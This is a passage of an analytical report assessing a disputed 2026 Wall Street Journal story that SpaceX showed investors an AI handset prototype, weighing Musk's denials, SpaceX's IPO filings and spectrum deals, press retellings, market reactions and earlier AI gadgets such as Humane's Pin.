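According to PYMNTS, the Journal's sources also connected the prototype with Musk's plan for an "everything app", which he had promoted since buying Twitter in 2022. The plan follows Asian "super apps" such as Tencent's WeChat and Ant's Alipay. A WeChat user can message friends, pay a shop, order dinner and book a train without leaving the app. eWeek describes the reported device as an extension of this idea, with one AI-driven interface doing the work of dozens of separate apps.

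X has built some of the pieces, including X Money, a payment service with accounts for spending and saving. PYMNTS reports that customers can use it to pay rent, send a wire or mail a check. Grok could supply the interface, but X doesn't control the phones its app runs on.

That gives Musk a motive for making a device, but not a pressing one, because Tencent made WeChat the model for such apps while running it on other companies' phones. Musk had also talked about the everything app for years, so anyone who followed him could have guessed that he would want to put it on a device. The connection makes the Journal's story more plausible but doesn't show that its sources had inside knowledge.

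### The Reuters report of February 2026

Six days after Musk's reply to Côté, Reuters reported that SpaceX's plans for Starlink ahead of the IPO included a mobile device connected to Starlink "that could rival smartphones". Roulette, the reporter, attributed this to three people familiar with the plans, who also told him that SpaceX had had such plans for years. They gave no design or date, and SpaceX did not respond to his request for comment.

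Within hours, Musk wrote to an X user who had shared the story, "We are not developing a phone." He also wrote that "Reuters lies relentlessly", according to ChannelNews' *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX is Building a Starlink Phone*.

The Reuters report and Musk's denial are easier to reconcile than his tone suggests, because Reuters reported plans, and a company can have plans for years without developing anything. TechRadar's *Is Starlink really making a phone?* suggests that Musk described a device he would like to make one day, then clarified that nobody was working on it yet. Saleem, in *SpaceX Tipped To Launch Its Own Starlink Phone*, reads the denial the same way and adds that it does not rule out a later product.

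Others thought it settled the matter. Fact Crescendo's *No, SpaceX Is Not Developing a “Starlink Phone” to Rival Smartphones* has a flat denial as its title, but the article finds only that posts about a Starlink phone overstated what anyone had confirmed publicly.

Musk's February answer could have been true even if the device that the Journal described in July existed. The Journal called it "handset-like", and a gadget that runs an AI assistant and can't make calls is arguably not a phone. SpaceX could also have started work on it after February 5, 18 weeks before it priced its shares on June 11. That is plenty of time to make a convincing model, and probably enough to get a Snapdragon development kit running a modified version of Android, though not to write a new operating system.

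If the project was already under way in February, the accuracy of Musk's answer that month depends on what counts as a "phone". He could say the device isn't one, though that defense is a little awkward because a week before that answer he had accepted Côté's term "Starlink phone" for a device that he said would be very different from current phones. The defense is still possible, so the February answer is at most weak evidence against the July story.

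Reuters' story modestly supports the Journal's report, because both reported, five months apart, that people familiar with SpaceX's plans had told them about a mobile device. But they may have spoken to some of the same people, and Reuters' sources described an intention rather than a device anyone had seen.

### Denials of reports about valuations and funding

Musk often denies press reports, and later events have tested some of those denials. The most similar case came a month before the Journal's story about the device. On May 29, 2026, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to Cut IPO Value Goal to at Least $1.8 Trillion* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said SpaceX had lowered its valuation target from more than $2 trillion after talking to advisers and investors. NDTV (2026) reported that Musk's whole reply was "False".

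Five days later SpaceX announced a price of $135 a share, which it made final on June 11. *SpaceX reveals its share price and record valuation* (Roytburg, 2026) put the valuation at $1.77 trillion, so Bloomberg's number was about 2% too high. Bloomberg was right that SpaceX had lowered its target if its earlier report of a target above $2 trillion was also right. Musk could argue that SpaceX never had that higher target and so had nothing to lower. But a reader who took "False" to mean that the company would go public at more than $2 trillion would have been wrong within a week.

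In December 2025, the Journal reported that SpaceX was arranging a share sale that would value it at $800 billion. Musk wrote that press claims of SpaceX "raising money at $800B" were not accurate. About a week later, the company's chief financial officer told shareholders about a sale at $421 a share, which valued SpaceX at roughly $800 billion. Musk's statement was literally true, because in this kind of sale employees and existing investors sell their own shares and the company raises no money. But the Journal had described that kind of sale, and many people who read his post probably concluded that the $800 billion figure was wrong.

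A month earlier, CNBC had reported that xAI had raised $15 billion, and Musk had again answered "False". On January 6, 2026, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, exceeding the round's $15 billion target. CNBC may have reported the raise too early, since the round had evidently not closed in November. But Musk's answer left out that xAI was raising about as much money as CNBC had reported.

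### Denials of reports about products and plans

Musk's clearest failed denial was about a car. On April 5, 2024, Reuters reported that Tesla had scrapped its long-promised inexpensive model, which investors expected to cost about $25,000. Reuters cited three sources and company messages its reporters had seen. Musk wrote, "Reuters is lying (again)." That October he told investors that a regular $25,000 model would be "pointless". In 2025 Tesla introduced cheaper versions of its existing Model 3 and Model Y, starting at about $37,000, but not the car that Reuters had reported cancelled. Reuters had stronger evidence for its story than the Journal is known to have for the device, since no account of the July story mentions a document.

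The Journal's September 2024 report is the closest in subject, because it too concerned something investors had reportedly seen, in this case a proposed agreement between Tesla and xAI. *Elon Musk’s xAI startup could help Tesla with FSD* (Ma, 2024) summarizes the report. Under the proposal, Tesla would license xAI's models for its driver-assistance software, a voice assistant and its humanoid robot, and would pay xAI a share of the revenue. The companies had discussed splitting the revenue from the driving software evenly.

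Musk's reply, which Teslarati (2024) reprints, begins, "Haven't read the article, but the above is not accurate." He added that Tesla had learned a lot from xAI's engineers but had no need to license anything, and that xAI's models were far too big to run on a car's computer.

No such licensing deal has become public. That supports Musk, but the Journal had reported a proposal, and most proposals are never carried out. Parts of the wider story did come true. Tesla put Grok in its cars as a voice assistant in July 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. Nobody outside the companies can say whether investors saw the proposal. The device story could easily end the same way, with no product and no proof either way about what investors saw.

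This exchange also shows that Musk sometimes denies stories he hasn't read. "The above" was another user's post about the Journal's article. In May 2026 he replied to a post by the financial site ZeroHedge about Bloomberg's report, according to Teslarati, and in July he replied to the post that its author later deleted. Such denials reflect his view of someone's summary, not necessarily of the article.

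### Denials that held up

The rumors of a "Tesla Pi" phone were false, as Musk said. In *No, Elon Musk has not announced a Tesla mobile phone*, Summers (2024) found hundreds of posts announcing such a phone and noted that the rumors were already several years old. The phone supposedly charged itself in sunlight and connected to Starlink. In one version that VERA Files examined, it also offered an "Earth-Moon-Mars connection". O'Rourke traced a $299 price to a Facebook post with an AI-generated picture of Musk.

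Many of the posts said the phone would launch at the end of 2024. Check Your Fact's *No, A Tesla Smartphone Will Not Be Released* (2024) found on December 27 that Tesla had not announced one. Fact Crescendo's *Is Tesla Launching a Pi Smartphone with Revolutionary Features?* covers a later version of the rumor, in which the price had risen to $799 and the rival was the iPhone 17.

These denials were correct, but they are weak evidence about the July one. Strangers on Facebook had made up the phone, and no reporter had a source for it. Musk was honest about an obvious hoax, but he might respond differently when a newspaper finds out something true that he would rather keep quiet.

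Some of Musk's denials can't be judged true or false. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink during talks over a minerals deal. Musk accused Reuters of lying, according to Charter 97's *Elon Musk Personally Responds To Rumors About Disconnecting Ukraine From Starlink*. Ukraine kept its access, but that doesn't settle whether anyone made the threat. His February 2026 answer about the phone can't be judged yet either. The Journal's July story would support Reuters' report about the phone if it were true, but that story is itself disputed.

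### Why these cases give no reliable rate

The cases above can't show how often Musk's denials are wrong. People remember a denial that later events contradict, but they forget a correct denial along with the inaccurate story. Any list compiled from memory will therefore contain too many failed denials.

How many of the denials failed is also a matter of judgment. Five of them concern sourced reports about cars, funding, valuations or licensing. A generous judge might say that only the denial about Tesla's cheaper car clearly failed, because the others were literally true or at least arguable. A harsh judge might say that four failed and only the licensing story remains open. Even if the five were a random sample, one failure in five would be consistent with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 1% to 72%, and four in five with a rate of 28% to 99%.

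A denial is informative only if Musk is more likely to deny a false report than a true one, and the failure rate doesn't quite measure that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a report has a 50% chance of being true and that Musk denies 90% of false reports. If he denies only 10% of true ones, his denial should cut the reader's estimate to 10%. If he denies 80% of true ones, the estimate should fall only to 47%.

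The remembered cases show that Musk sometimes flatly denies reports that turn out to be substantially right, so the first of those scenarios looks too favorable to him. They don't show how often he does this. Finding out would require listing every report about his companies over some period that relied on unnamed sources, whether or not he answered it, and checking how each turned out. Nobody is known to have done this.

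Even a complete list of Musk's earlier denials would be of limited use in judging his denial of the device. Share prices and funding rounds eventually become public, so his statements about them can be checked, but a prototype that SpaceX showed to a few investors and then put away might never become public.

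## What SpaceX's filings, investor calls and contracts show

A plan to sell a device would be much harder to hide than a prototype, partly because SpaceX would have to tell shareholders about any plan big enough to matter to them. If the company was about to sell a device in mid-2026, there should be signs of it in its prospectus and investor calls.

SpaceX also has more to lose from an error in its prospectus than Musk has from one in a post on X. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue the company over a material misstatement or omission in its registration statement without having to prove that anyone meant to mislead them.

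### Phones in the IPO prospectus

SpaceX defines Starlink Mobile in the glossary of its June 3 prospectus as a service that connects "everyday smartphones" to satellites. It writes in the summary that customers can use "their existing phones" in more places. SpaceX doesn't mention a handset of its own or a consumer AI device in either section.

The summary lists seven growth strategies for SpaceX's AI business, including making more money from its consumer AI products, designing its own chips and launching "digital human augmentation". A device would have fitted easily into this list, but none is explicitly mentioned. "Digital human augmentation" probably refers to software rather than a device, because SpaceX uses similar words for Macrohard, a project with Tesla to build AI agents that operate computers.

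The prospectus separately lists future markets that include space tourism, asteroid mining and energy production on Mars, so SpaceX evidently didn't leave ideas out for being far-fetched. It might still have left out a device to keep it secret, since OpenAI or Apple could respond to the news. Disclosing an interest in asteroid mining carries little of that risk.

SpaceX estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI (infrastructure, consumer subscriptions, advertising and business applications) and $740 billion for Starlink Mobile. None of the categories covers phones or other consumer gadgets. A company about to sell handsets would have had good reason to include them in such a generous estimate, so the omission suggests that in June SpaceX had no firm plan to sell one.

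SpaceX also told investors that Starlink Mobile had no direct contracts with handset manufacturers, according to Fierce Network's *What the SpaceX IPO filing says about Starlink Mobile’s wireless ambitions*. SpaceX expected its partners, the mobile carriers, to supply customers with suitable phones because carriers buy phones in huge numbers. Starlink Mobile is therefore unlikely to have hired a company to mass-produce a handset, but SpaceX's engineers could have built a prototype themselves, or one could have come from the AI business.

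Another passage, only loosely relevant to the reported device, is about Terafab, a chip-making project with Tesla and Intel. SpaceX wrote that one of Terafab's two kinds of chip would run AI outside data centers, "primarily" in Tesla's robots and vehicles. That wording doesn't rule out a pocket device, but the prototype in the Journal's story had a Qualcomm chip.

SpaceX also warned investors that Apple or Google could remove its apps for breaking their rules, including rules on content, and that this could seriously limit its ability to distribute them. A device of its own would reduce that risk, but SpaceX didn't propose one as a solution.

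### The August 4 earnings call

SpaceX (2026) published an official transcript of its first earnings call as a listed company, held five weeks after the Journal's story. Musk, president Gwynne Shotwell and chief financial officer Bret Johnsen spoke on the call, and none of them mentioned a handset or a consumer AI device. Phones came up only as devices that Starlink connects to, as when Musk spoke of reaching "cell phones on the ground".

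Musk talked at some length about new versions of Grok and the computing power behind it, but not about new hardware for using it. Johnsen named three areas for heavy investment: the Starship rocket, the next Starlink satellites for broadband and mobile service, and data centers for AI. If SpaceX had been preparing to manufacture millions of devices, he would probably have listed that too.

Nobody asked about the Journal's story either. Eight analysts asked questions, seven of them from banks that had helped sell the IPO shares. They may have thought Musk's denial had settled the matter, or preferred to use their few minutes to ask about businesses that already made money. SpaceX also answered four questions about Starship, satellites and a software acquisition, which individual shareholders had submitted and voted on in advance. A shareholder may well have submitted a question about the device,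 but SpaceX didn't read one out.

### The plan to become a mobile carrier

SpaceX told investors that it planned to sell mobile service on a much larger scale. In mid-2026 Starlink Mobile reached customers through about 30 local carriers and used about 5 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum, enough for a basic service, mostly in places without a cell tower. In its prospectus, quoted by Fierce Network, SpaceX said it aimed for the next version to provide service "on par with terrestrial mobile networks".

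SpaceX needed its own spectrum for that, and it bought most of it from EchoStar, a satellite and wireless company. The first agreement, in September 2025, was for about $17 billion, as Reuters reported in *Musk’s SpaceX strikes $17b deal to boost Starlink 5G expansion* (2025). Half of the price was in cash and half in SpaceX stock, according to *SpaceX buys $17 billion worth of satellite spectrum to beef up Starlink*. In November the companies amended the agreement to add another set of licenses for about $2.6 billion, all in stock, as Patton (2025) described in *Spectrum License Portfolio Sold to SpaceX*.

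Together the licenses cover 65 MHz nationwide. The FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, approved the sale on May 12. It also granted waivers that let SpaceX use the frequencies from satellites, ground stations or both, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *FCC Approves $40 Billion EchoStar Spectrum Sale to SpaceX, AT&T*. In return, SpaceX must use the spectrum intensively within a few years.

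Shotwell told analysts that the new spectrum and new satellites together would make the system about 100 times better. Going from 5 MHz to 65 MHz gives each satellite 13 times as much spectrum, and she expected about ten times as many satellites. Together, those increases would provide roughly 130 times the capacity, even without better satellites. In its order on the sale, the FCC expected the extra spectrum to take satellite service from texting to reliable voice and data.

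SpaceX plans to start launching the new mobile satellites in 2027 and to offer service on them by the end of that year, which is a tight schedule. Its current Falcon rockets can't launch them, so the plan depends on Starship, which had yet to put a working satellite into orbit at the time of the call. SpaceX also doesn't expect the EchoStar purchase to close until November 2027, weeks before the date Shotwell gave for service.

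Satellites alone could not easily serve a crowded city, so SpaceX also wants stations on the ground. Shotwell suggested attaching small cellular base stations, or femtocells, to Starlink dish mounts. Nearby phones would connect to the femtocell on the roof, and the dish would pass their calls and data to a satellite. Musk said SpaceX could spread many of these stations around instead of relying on large ones, which are expensive and hard to find sites for. Shotwell added that the company could install them as needed, without first spending many billions on low-band spectrum.

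### The low-band purchase in October

Two months later, on October 8, 2026, SpaceX nevertheless announced that it would buy low-band spectrum, the nationwide 800 MHz licenses of the private-equity firm Grain Management. Low-band signals travel farther and pass through walls and trees more easily than signals in the 2 GHz spectrum SpaceX was getting from EchoStar. SpaceX said it wanted to become a "major mobile carrier" (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX wants to become a 'major mobile carrier' with low-band spectrum acquisition*).

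SpaceX didn't disclose the price of Grain's 800 MHz licenses, according to KSL's *SpaceX takes aim at US wireless carriers with spectrum acquisition*, a Reuters story. Oberoi (2026), in *Starlink Mobile's latest move could spell trouble for the big three carriers*, gives the price as $8 billion and links to the announcement on SpaceX's website. CircleID's *SpaceX Agrees to Acquire Nationwide 800 MHz Spectrum for Starlink Mobile* gives the same figure but describes it as reported. If that figure is right, Grain would have made a large profit, because it agreed in March 2025 to buy the licenses from T-Mobile for $2.9 billion plus some spectrum of its own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Grain Looking to Market 800 MHz for Direct-to-Cell* (2026). T-Mobile, Starlink's first American partner, had in effect sold spectrum to a future competitor.

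| Agreed | Seller | Spectrum | Price | Approval and closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | EchoStar | 50 MHz (the AWS-4 and H-block bands) | About $17 billion | FCC approved it in May 2026; SpaceX expects to close in November 2027 |
| November 2025 | EchoStar | 15 MHz (the AWS-3 band) | About $2.6 billion | FCC approved it in May 2026 |
| October 2026 | Grain Management | Nationwide 800 MHz licenses | Reportedly $8 billion | Still needed FCC approval when SpaceX announced it |

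In the same week, the FCC authorized SpaceX to launch 15,000 mobile satellites, about 23 times as many as it had in orbit in March. Shares in T-Mobile, Verizon and AT&T fell nearly 7% in late trading on the day of the Grain announcement. Investors evidently took the carrier plan seriously, although Oberoi notes that it was still unclear how or when the network would develop.

KSL's story also quotes analysts at the investment bank William Blair, who expected SpaceX to bundle home internet with mobile service and thought it might include Grok. That would put Grok on many more phones without SpaceX making any of them.

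### The Qualcomm agreement in November

On November 4, Qualcomm announced that SpaceX had chosen its chips for Starlink Mobile. The agreement concerns network equipment, so it does not confirm the claim by the Journal's sources that the prototype contained a Qualcomm Snapdragon.

Qualcomm's press release, reprinted by WebWire as *SpaceX Selects Qualcomm to Accelerate Starlink Mobile’s Nationwide 5G Network*, names two of its Dragonwing products, one for the radio units that exchange signals with phones and one for processing those signals inside the base station. The radio units will have 64 paths for sending and 64 for receiving, so a station can aim separate beams at many phones at once. SpaceX plans to start installing the stations in 2027 and reach tens of thousands of sites over several years.

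The release doesn't mention a SpaceX handset, and Snapdragon appears only in the standard text about Qualcomm's trademarks at the end. *Qualcomm wins Starlink Mobile infrastructure deal as SpaceX advances terrestrial network* (Hsiao, 2026) also treats the agreement as an infrastructure deal. IEEE ComSoc, the communications society of an engineers' association, stresses that the deal covers only the ground-based part of Starlink Mobile, not the link between phones and satellites.

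Radio units with 64 paths usually go on towers and large buildings, not on household dishes, so by November SpaceX's plan seems to have included the kind of large station that Musk had hoped in August to avoid.

The agreement may help explain why Qualcomm didn't answer questions about the Journal's story in July. A contract for tens of thousands of sites probably took months to negotiate. If the two companies were already talking by then, Qualcomm had a good reason not to discuss SpaceX with reporters, whether or not a Snapdragon prototype existed.

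Such talks could also have started a false rumor if someone heard that SpaceX was working with Qualcomm and assumed the work was on a phone. There is no evidence that this happened, and it wouldn't explain why the Journal's sources described a slim device that investors had seen.

### Does a carrier need its own phone?

The carrier plan gives SpaceX a reason to want a handset, because people can't use a network if their phones can't receive its frequencies. Musk said in 2025 that existing phones couldn't use the first EchoStar frequencies. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that Starlink Mobile's long-term success would depend partly on future handset upgrades, according to GSMA's *SpaceX IPO filing positions Starlink Mobile as next-generation wireless competitor*.

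Phone makers have little reason to add frequencies for a network that hardly anyone uses, and few people will join a network that their phones don't support. SpaceX was counting on the carriers to solve this problem, but it now intends to take customers from some of them. AT&T and Verizon are unlikely to press Apple to support a competitor's frequencies. With its own phone, SpaceX could guarantee that at least one model worked on the new network from the first day.

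However, the plan also works with other companies' phones, and SpaceX has described it to investors that way. Most existing phones already support the 800 MHz band, as KSL notes, so the Grain purchase makes a SpaceX handset less necessary than it was in July. In March, Qualcomm (2026) announced a modem with built-in support for 5G from satellites. Other manufacturers can put it in their phones, although the phones also need radio parts for SpaceX's frequencies.

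SpaceX could also solve the problem by paying manufacturers to support its frequencies, or by subsidizing suitable phones for new customers as carriers have done for decades. It could even put its name on a phone that another company designs and makes, as T-Mobile does with its inexpensive REVVL models. The three big American carriers together serve most of the country without designing their own phones.

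The carrier plan is also a better argument for an ordinary phone than for the device in the Journal's story. A carrier needs a phone that people will buy, with the right radios and all the usual apps. The reported device had its own operating system, which would make it harder to sell to people who want those apps. No retelling of the story mentions a cellular connection either. SpaceX's worry about app stores is a much better argument for that device than the carrier plan is.

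### What silence in a filing can show

Companies must disclose material plans and risks, but not every prototype. Under the SEC's Regulation S-K, which sets out what a prospectus must cover, companies must describe their development of new products only where this is material to understanding the business as a whole. Until the SEC rewrote the rule in 2020, the rule mentioned prototypes by name, but only for important products that the company had already made public. SpaceX's prospectus included a common warning that risks the company considered immaterial might turn out to matter.

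SpaceX's size makes this threshold very high. The company made capital expenditures of $18.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $200 million a day. A hypothetical $50 million prototype would have equaled about six hours of that spending, and a device built around a ready-made chip would probably have cost less. SpaceX could have built several such prototypes without having to tell shareholders.

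A product launch would be harder to leave out of the prospectus, because it would bring new risks, such as recalls and unsold inventory, that a careful lawyer would want to disclose. SpaceX's silence is therefore fairly good evidence that it was not about to launch a device in the summer of 2026, but very weak evidence about whether it had a prototype.

Silence on an earnings call is even weaker evidence, because executives choose what to discuss. On August 4 Shotwell refused to say what the ground network would cost, and Musk put off a question about a planned acquisition. When John Hodulik, an analyst at UBS, asked whether SpaceX wanted more spectrum after the EchoStar purchase, Shotwell answered only the other parts of his question. Nine weeks later the company announced the Grain purchase, reportedly worth $8 billion. SpaceX may not have decided to buy by the time of the call, but an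 investor who took Shotwell's silence to mean that it had all the spectrum it wanted would have been wrong.

If investors did see a device before the IPO, its absence from the prospectus is also a hint that SpaceX did not consider it important. The company could be sued over the prospectus, so its lawyers would have worried about leaving out something important that investors had been shown in private. They would have worried much less about leaving out an experiment that SpaceX might never sell, which is how the company reportedly described the device to investors.

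## How the press and the stock market took the story

At least two dozen news outlets and blogs wrote about the reported device, most of them on July 1 or 2. By early morning in New York on July 2, the story had appeared in Korean, French and Ukrainian. None of the outlets is known to have had its own source on the device, so the amount of coverage doesn't indicate whether the Journal was right.

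### How outlets presented the report

The more careful outlets attributed the story to the Journal and gave Musk's denial equal prominence. SiliconANGLE used the headline "Report: SpaceX showed investors an AI device before IPO; Musk denies it", and Engadget also put the denial in its headline. TechRepublic called the story a "disputed investor-roadshow report". The French technology site Clubic ended the headline of *Elon Musk dément que SpaceX teste un appareil IA inédit* (2026) by asking whether readers could believe Musk, a fair question that could also be asked about the Journal's sources.

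Three other outlets stated the prototype as fact in their headlines and attributed the story to the Journal only in the text. MacRumors ran "Elon Musk's SpaceX Showed Off Prototype AI Device" and left the denial to the last sentence of its article. The Decoder also changed the Journal's "handset-like device" to a smartphone in its headline, "SpaceX shows investors a slim AI smartphone prototype powered by xAI technology". PYMNTS ran "SpaceX Investors Get Preview of Musk's AI Handset". Its article mentions Musk's February denial of a phone but not the denial he had made the day before the article, so a reader could easily think he hadn't responded to the Journal's report.

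Several outlets mixed the Journal's claims with guesses. *SpaceX Reportedly Developing an AI Smartphone, but Musk Denies It* (2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Financial News, gives the device a touchscreen in its first sentence, but later shows that this was inferred from a comparison with the Rabbit R1. PhoneArena reported the denial and added that "there's rarely smoke without fire", but the Tesla Pi hoax is a good reason not to assume that here.

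### How details changed as the story spread

Some outlets were several steps away from anyone who might have seen the device. InternetUA's *Маск заперечив повідомлення WSJ про прототип ШІ-гаджета SpaceX* (2026) credits the Ukrainian news site zn.ua for an article based on a Reuters story about the Journal's report.

A remark about SpaceX's manufacturing ability changed considerably as outlets repeated it. The Next Web wrote that SpaceX had manufacturing expertise through Tesla and access to the chips needed to run AI on a device. InternetUA has nearly the same sentence in Ukrainian but wrongly calls Tesla a SpaceX subsidiary. Financial News attributes a similar remark to "industry observers". By July 6, *SpaceX is reportedly working on an ‘AI device’ to rival the smartphone* (2026), on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, reported that some observers found the Journal's report credible because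 SpaceX and Tesla could produce hardware at scale.

These versions probably come from a single article, perhaps TechCrunch's, which Financial News cites. If so, one journalist's aside became the opinion of unnamed experts within five days. The argument is also weak, since many companies that could build a slim handset never do.

The source of the reporting also became unclear. *Thinner Than an iPhone*, a post on a gadget shop's blog, credits the Journal at the start but later says that "sources familiar with the matter" describe the project as at an early stage. Someone who read only that later paragraph might think the shop had talked to people inside SpaceX.

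| Detail | Closest known version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Not described | A touchscreen (Financial News) |
| Time of the showing | Before the IPO | A few days before the IPO (Clubic) |
| Whether the showings continued | SpaceX had shown the device | SpaceX "has begun showing" it (TechSpot) |
| Musk's words | "Utterly false" | "Completely false" (Financial News); "utterly incorrect" (TechCentral.ie) |
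| Tesla | A separate company | A subsidiary of SpaceX (InternetUA) |

Most of these changes are small, and translation probably explains some of them. But a reader who compares several articles may mistake the extra details for information from new sources.

### Counting repetitions as confirmation

At least one site mistook repeated coverage for independent confirmation. In *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX AI Phone Prototype Report*, Torres (2026) wrote that MacRumors, Engadget and TechCrunch had "covered the story independently", and took this as a sign that the Journal's reporting had held up under scrutiny. But MacRumors and Engadget both attribute the story to the Journal, and Financial News' summary of TechCrunch's article shows no sign of new sources.

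Torres also credits Engadget with adding the "crucial detail" that the device would let people use xAI's models without a smartphone. Engadget presents this as part of what the gadget "was reported to offer", so it isn't a separate finding.

These retellings are almost no evidence of whether the story is true, because outlets would have repeated a Journal story about Elon Musk, an AI gadget and the largest IPO in history either way. Someone who thought the Journal had a 60% chance of being right before reading twenty retellings should still think 60% afterwards.

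A report from a newsroom with its own sources would be stronger evidence than any number of articles repeating the Journal's. Suppose such a newsroom were five times as likely to find someone who had seen the device if SpaceX had shown it than if it had not. One independent report would then raise the probability that SpaceX had shown it from 60% to about 88%. The figure of five is invented, but the conclusion holds for any number well above one.

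Several newsrooms were well placed to find such sources. Three people had talked to Reuters about a Starlink mobile device in February, and Bloomberg had reported on SpaceX's private plans throughout the spring. Yet the Reuters story of July 1, as InternetUA relays it, attributes every detail of the device to the Journal. Rival newsrooms usually try to match a story like this, so the lack of a second sourced report after five months is modest evidence against the Journal's account. The evidence is only modest because SpaceX may have shown the device to very few people, all of whom had good reason to keep quiet.

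### "Slimmer than an iPhone"

Outlets that compared the device with an iPhone were repeating the Journal's story. PYMNTS attributes the comparison to the Journal's sources, and The Gadgeteer puts "slimmer than an iPhone" in quotation marks in its summary of the report. Saleem used the phrase in a headline within an hour and a half of Musk's denial.

The known *International Business Times* articles about a SpaceX phone were published before the Journal's story, so they add nothing about the device. IBTimes UK's *Is A Starlink Smartphone Coming?* covers Reuters' February report, Musk's denial of it and his earlier remarks about a different kind of phone.

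The other article, IBTimes UK's *There Is No Tesla Pi Phone*, dates from 2025. Its headline suggests that Musk "could be cooking up" a Starlink phone instead, but the article is mainly about a service that connects ordinary phones to satellites. It quotes Shotwell saying the company was working with chip manufacturers "to get the proper chips in phones", by which she meant other companies' phones.

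### What commentators thought the device was for

The most common guess was that the device would connect through Starlink. The Next Web thought it would give SpaceX hardware, software and connectivity "under one roof", and The Gadgeteer suggested that such a device could work without a carrier in places where no phone works today. Both based their guesses on SpaceX's satellites, spectrum and plans for mobile service.

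The Gadgeteer also points out that Starlink's existing service for phones has little bandwidth. This limit would matter less for a chatbot than for most phone uses, because a 300-word answer from Grok is only about 2 kilobytes. But a minute of video at a modest 3 megabits per second is more than 10,000 times as large. The device that Musk described to Joe Rogan, which would generate whatever video its user wanted to see, would therefore need a much better network or a lot of computing power of its own.

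Another popular guess was that Musk wanted a way around Apple and Google. The Next Web mentioned platform fees and restrictions, while The Decoder noted that the two companies' platforms host xAI's chatbot. This guess has a stronger basis than most of the speculation, since SpaceX warned investors that it depends on app stores. The main objection, from The Gadgeteer, is that SpaceX would have to persuade developers to write apps for a new operating system.

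The Chinese site Huxiu had the most unusual idea, a handset that would earn money for its owner by renting out its idle computing power. Musk has suggested something similar for parked Teslas, but a car has a far larger battery and better cooling. A phone might sustain 5 watts of computing while plugged in. At that rate, SpaceX would need about 100 million phones to match the power draw of one 500-megawatt data center, and the phones would be much harder to coordinate.

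Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, made the best-known prediction of a SpaceX phone in October, after SpaceX announced its purchase of low-band spectrum. MacDailyNews' *Gene Munster* (2026) reprints his post, in which he acknowledged that Musk doesn't want to make a phone but wrote that he thought SpaceX "eventually will". He argued that a company controlling both the handset and the network could offer cheaper service and features that carriers couldn't match. He expected this to hurt Samsung more than Apple, because Apple's customers are more tied to its devices and services.

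Munster's argument depends on Starlink Mobile becoming a good network. Sunil (2026), in *SpaceX phone could challenge Samsung more than Apple, investor Gene Munster says*, reports that John Stankey, chief executive of rival AT&T, has questioned SpaceX's ambitions in cellular service on regulatory and technical grounds. Even with a good network, SpaceX could rely on other companies' phones instead of making its own.

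The prediction also has no deadline, so no particular date can prove it wrong. Munster didn't mention the prototype or claim to know anything about it. If SpaceX sold a phone in 2030, he would be right, but that wouldn't show what investors saw in the spring of 2026.

### Share prices on July 1 and 2

Qualcomm's shares moved most clearly with the story. The Next Web reported on July 1 that they had risen about 3% on the news. Financial News gives the same figure and writes that the shares rose despite Musk's denial.

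The rise didn't last. An undated Barchart article reports that Qualcomm fell 4.5% in afternoon trading after Musk's denial, then recovered slightly to $175.60, 3.4% below the previous day's close. If the article describes July 1, the shares probably rose when the Journal published its story and fell back once traders saw Musk's 2:31 pm post. If it describes July 2, the shares may have kept their gain overnight.

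Barchart also attributes the fall to Qualcomm's removal from several Russell stock indexes, which probably forced funds that track them to sell, and to a broader sell-off in chipmakers. According to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), the main index of semiconductor shares lost 6.3% on July 1. If Qualcomm's 3.4% loss came on the same day, the stock fell less than the index, and it's hard to say how much Musk's denial hurt it.

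The reported 3% rise in Qualcomm's shares is hard to justify by the device alone. Qualcomm has roughly a billion shares, so at about $180 each the rise added over $5 billion to the company's value. If Qualcomm earned $50 on each device, SpaceX would have to sell more than 100 million of them to match that sum, and SpaceX had reportedly told investors that it might not sell any. Some traders may have hoped for a broader partnership, and others may have expected the price to keep rising.

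Apple's shares rose 1.7% on July 1, closing at $294.38, and another 4.8% on July 2, according to Trading Economics' *US Stocks Diverge at the Close* (2026). Traders evidently didn't see the device as a serious threat to the iPhone, but we can't infer much more than that, because many investors were moving money out of chipmakers at the time and other large companies gained too. Microsoft, for example, rose 3% on July 1.

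The outlets that reported Qualcomm's rise didn't say how SpaceX's own shares moved on either day. The price was swinging too much for anyone to pick out the effect of a prototype worth perhaps 19 cents a share, as in the invented example earlier. According to a market report carried by Euronext, SpaceX's shares reached $225.64 during trading on June 16 and closed at $153.23 on June 26, a fall of 32% in ten days. The stock was also due to join the Nasdaq 100 on July 7, and J.P. Morgan estimated that funds tracking the index would buy $4.3 billion of it.

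Even a clear one-day price move would show only what traders believed or hoped. Most of them had read the same article and two-word denial as everyone else, and very few could have been at the showing. They were also trading on expected profits, not on whether the Journal was right about a meeting. A trader who was nearly sure that SpaceX had shown investors a prototype might still not buy shares if the device seemed unlikely to go on sale.

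Qualcomm won a large contract from SpaceX in November, for network equipment. Anyone who bought its shares in July hoping for business from SpaceX was right to expect SpaceX as a customer, whether or not the device existed.

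## What other AI devices show about the reported one

SpaceX would have been late to dedicated AI devices. Humane and Rabbit, two American startups, began shipping theirs in the spring of 2024. By the time of the Journal's story, OpenAI and Apple were reportedly working on several more. These projects give a rough idea of how plausible the reported device is and how likely SpaceX would have been to sell it.

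### The AI Pin and the R1

Humane's AI Pin was a small square computer that clipped to the wearer's clothes. It had a camera, a microphone and its own cellular connection, but no screen. The wearer asked a question aloud, and the Pin sent it to a server, then spoke the answer or projected it as text onto the wearer's palm with a laser. The Pin cost $700 plus $24 a month, or $988 for the first year.

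Humane sold fewer than 10,000 Pins, according to The Next Web. Reviewers complained that the Pin was slow, ran hot and often gave wrong answers. The Verge, citing internal sales data, reported in August 2024 that since May customers had returned more Pins than they bought. In February 2025 Humane sold its assets to HP for $116 million and shut down the servers, which left the Pins nearly useless.

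At full price, 10,000 Pins would have brought in about $7 million. HP paid more than 16 times that and got Humane's software, patents and many of its engineers, but it didn't keep the Pin on sale. HP evidently saw some value in the technology even though the product had failed.

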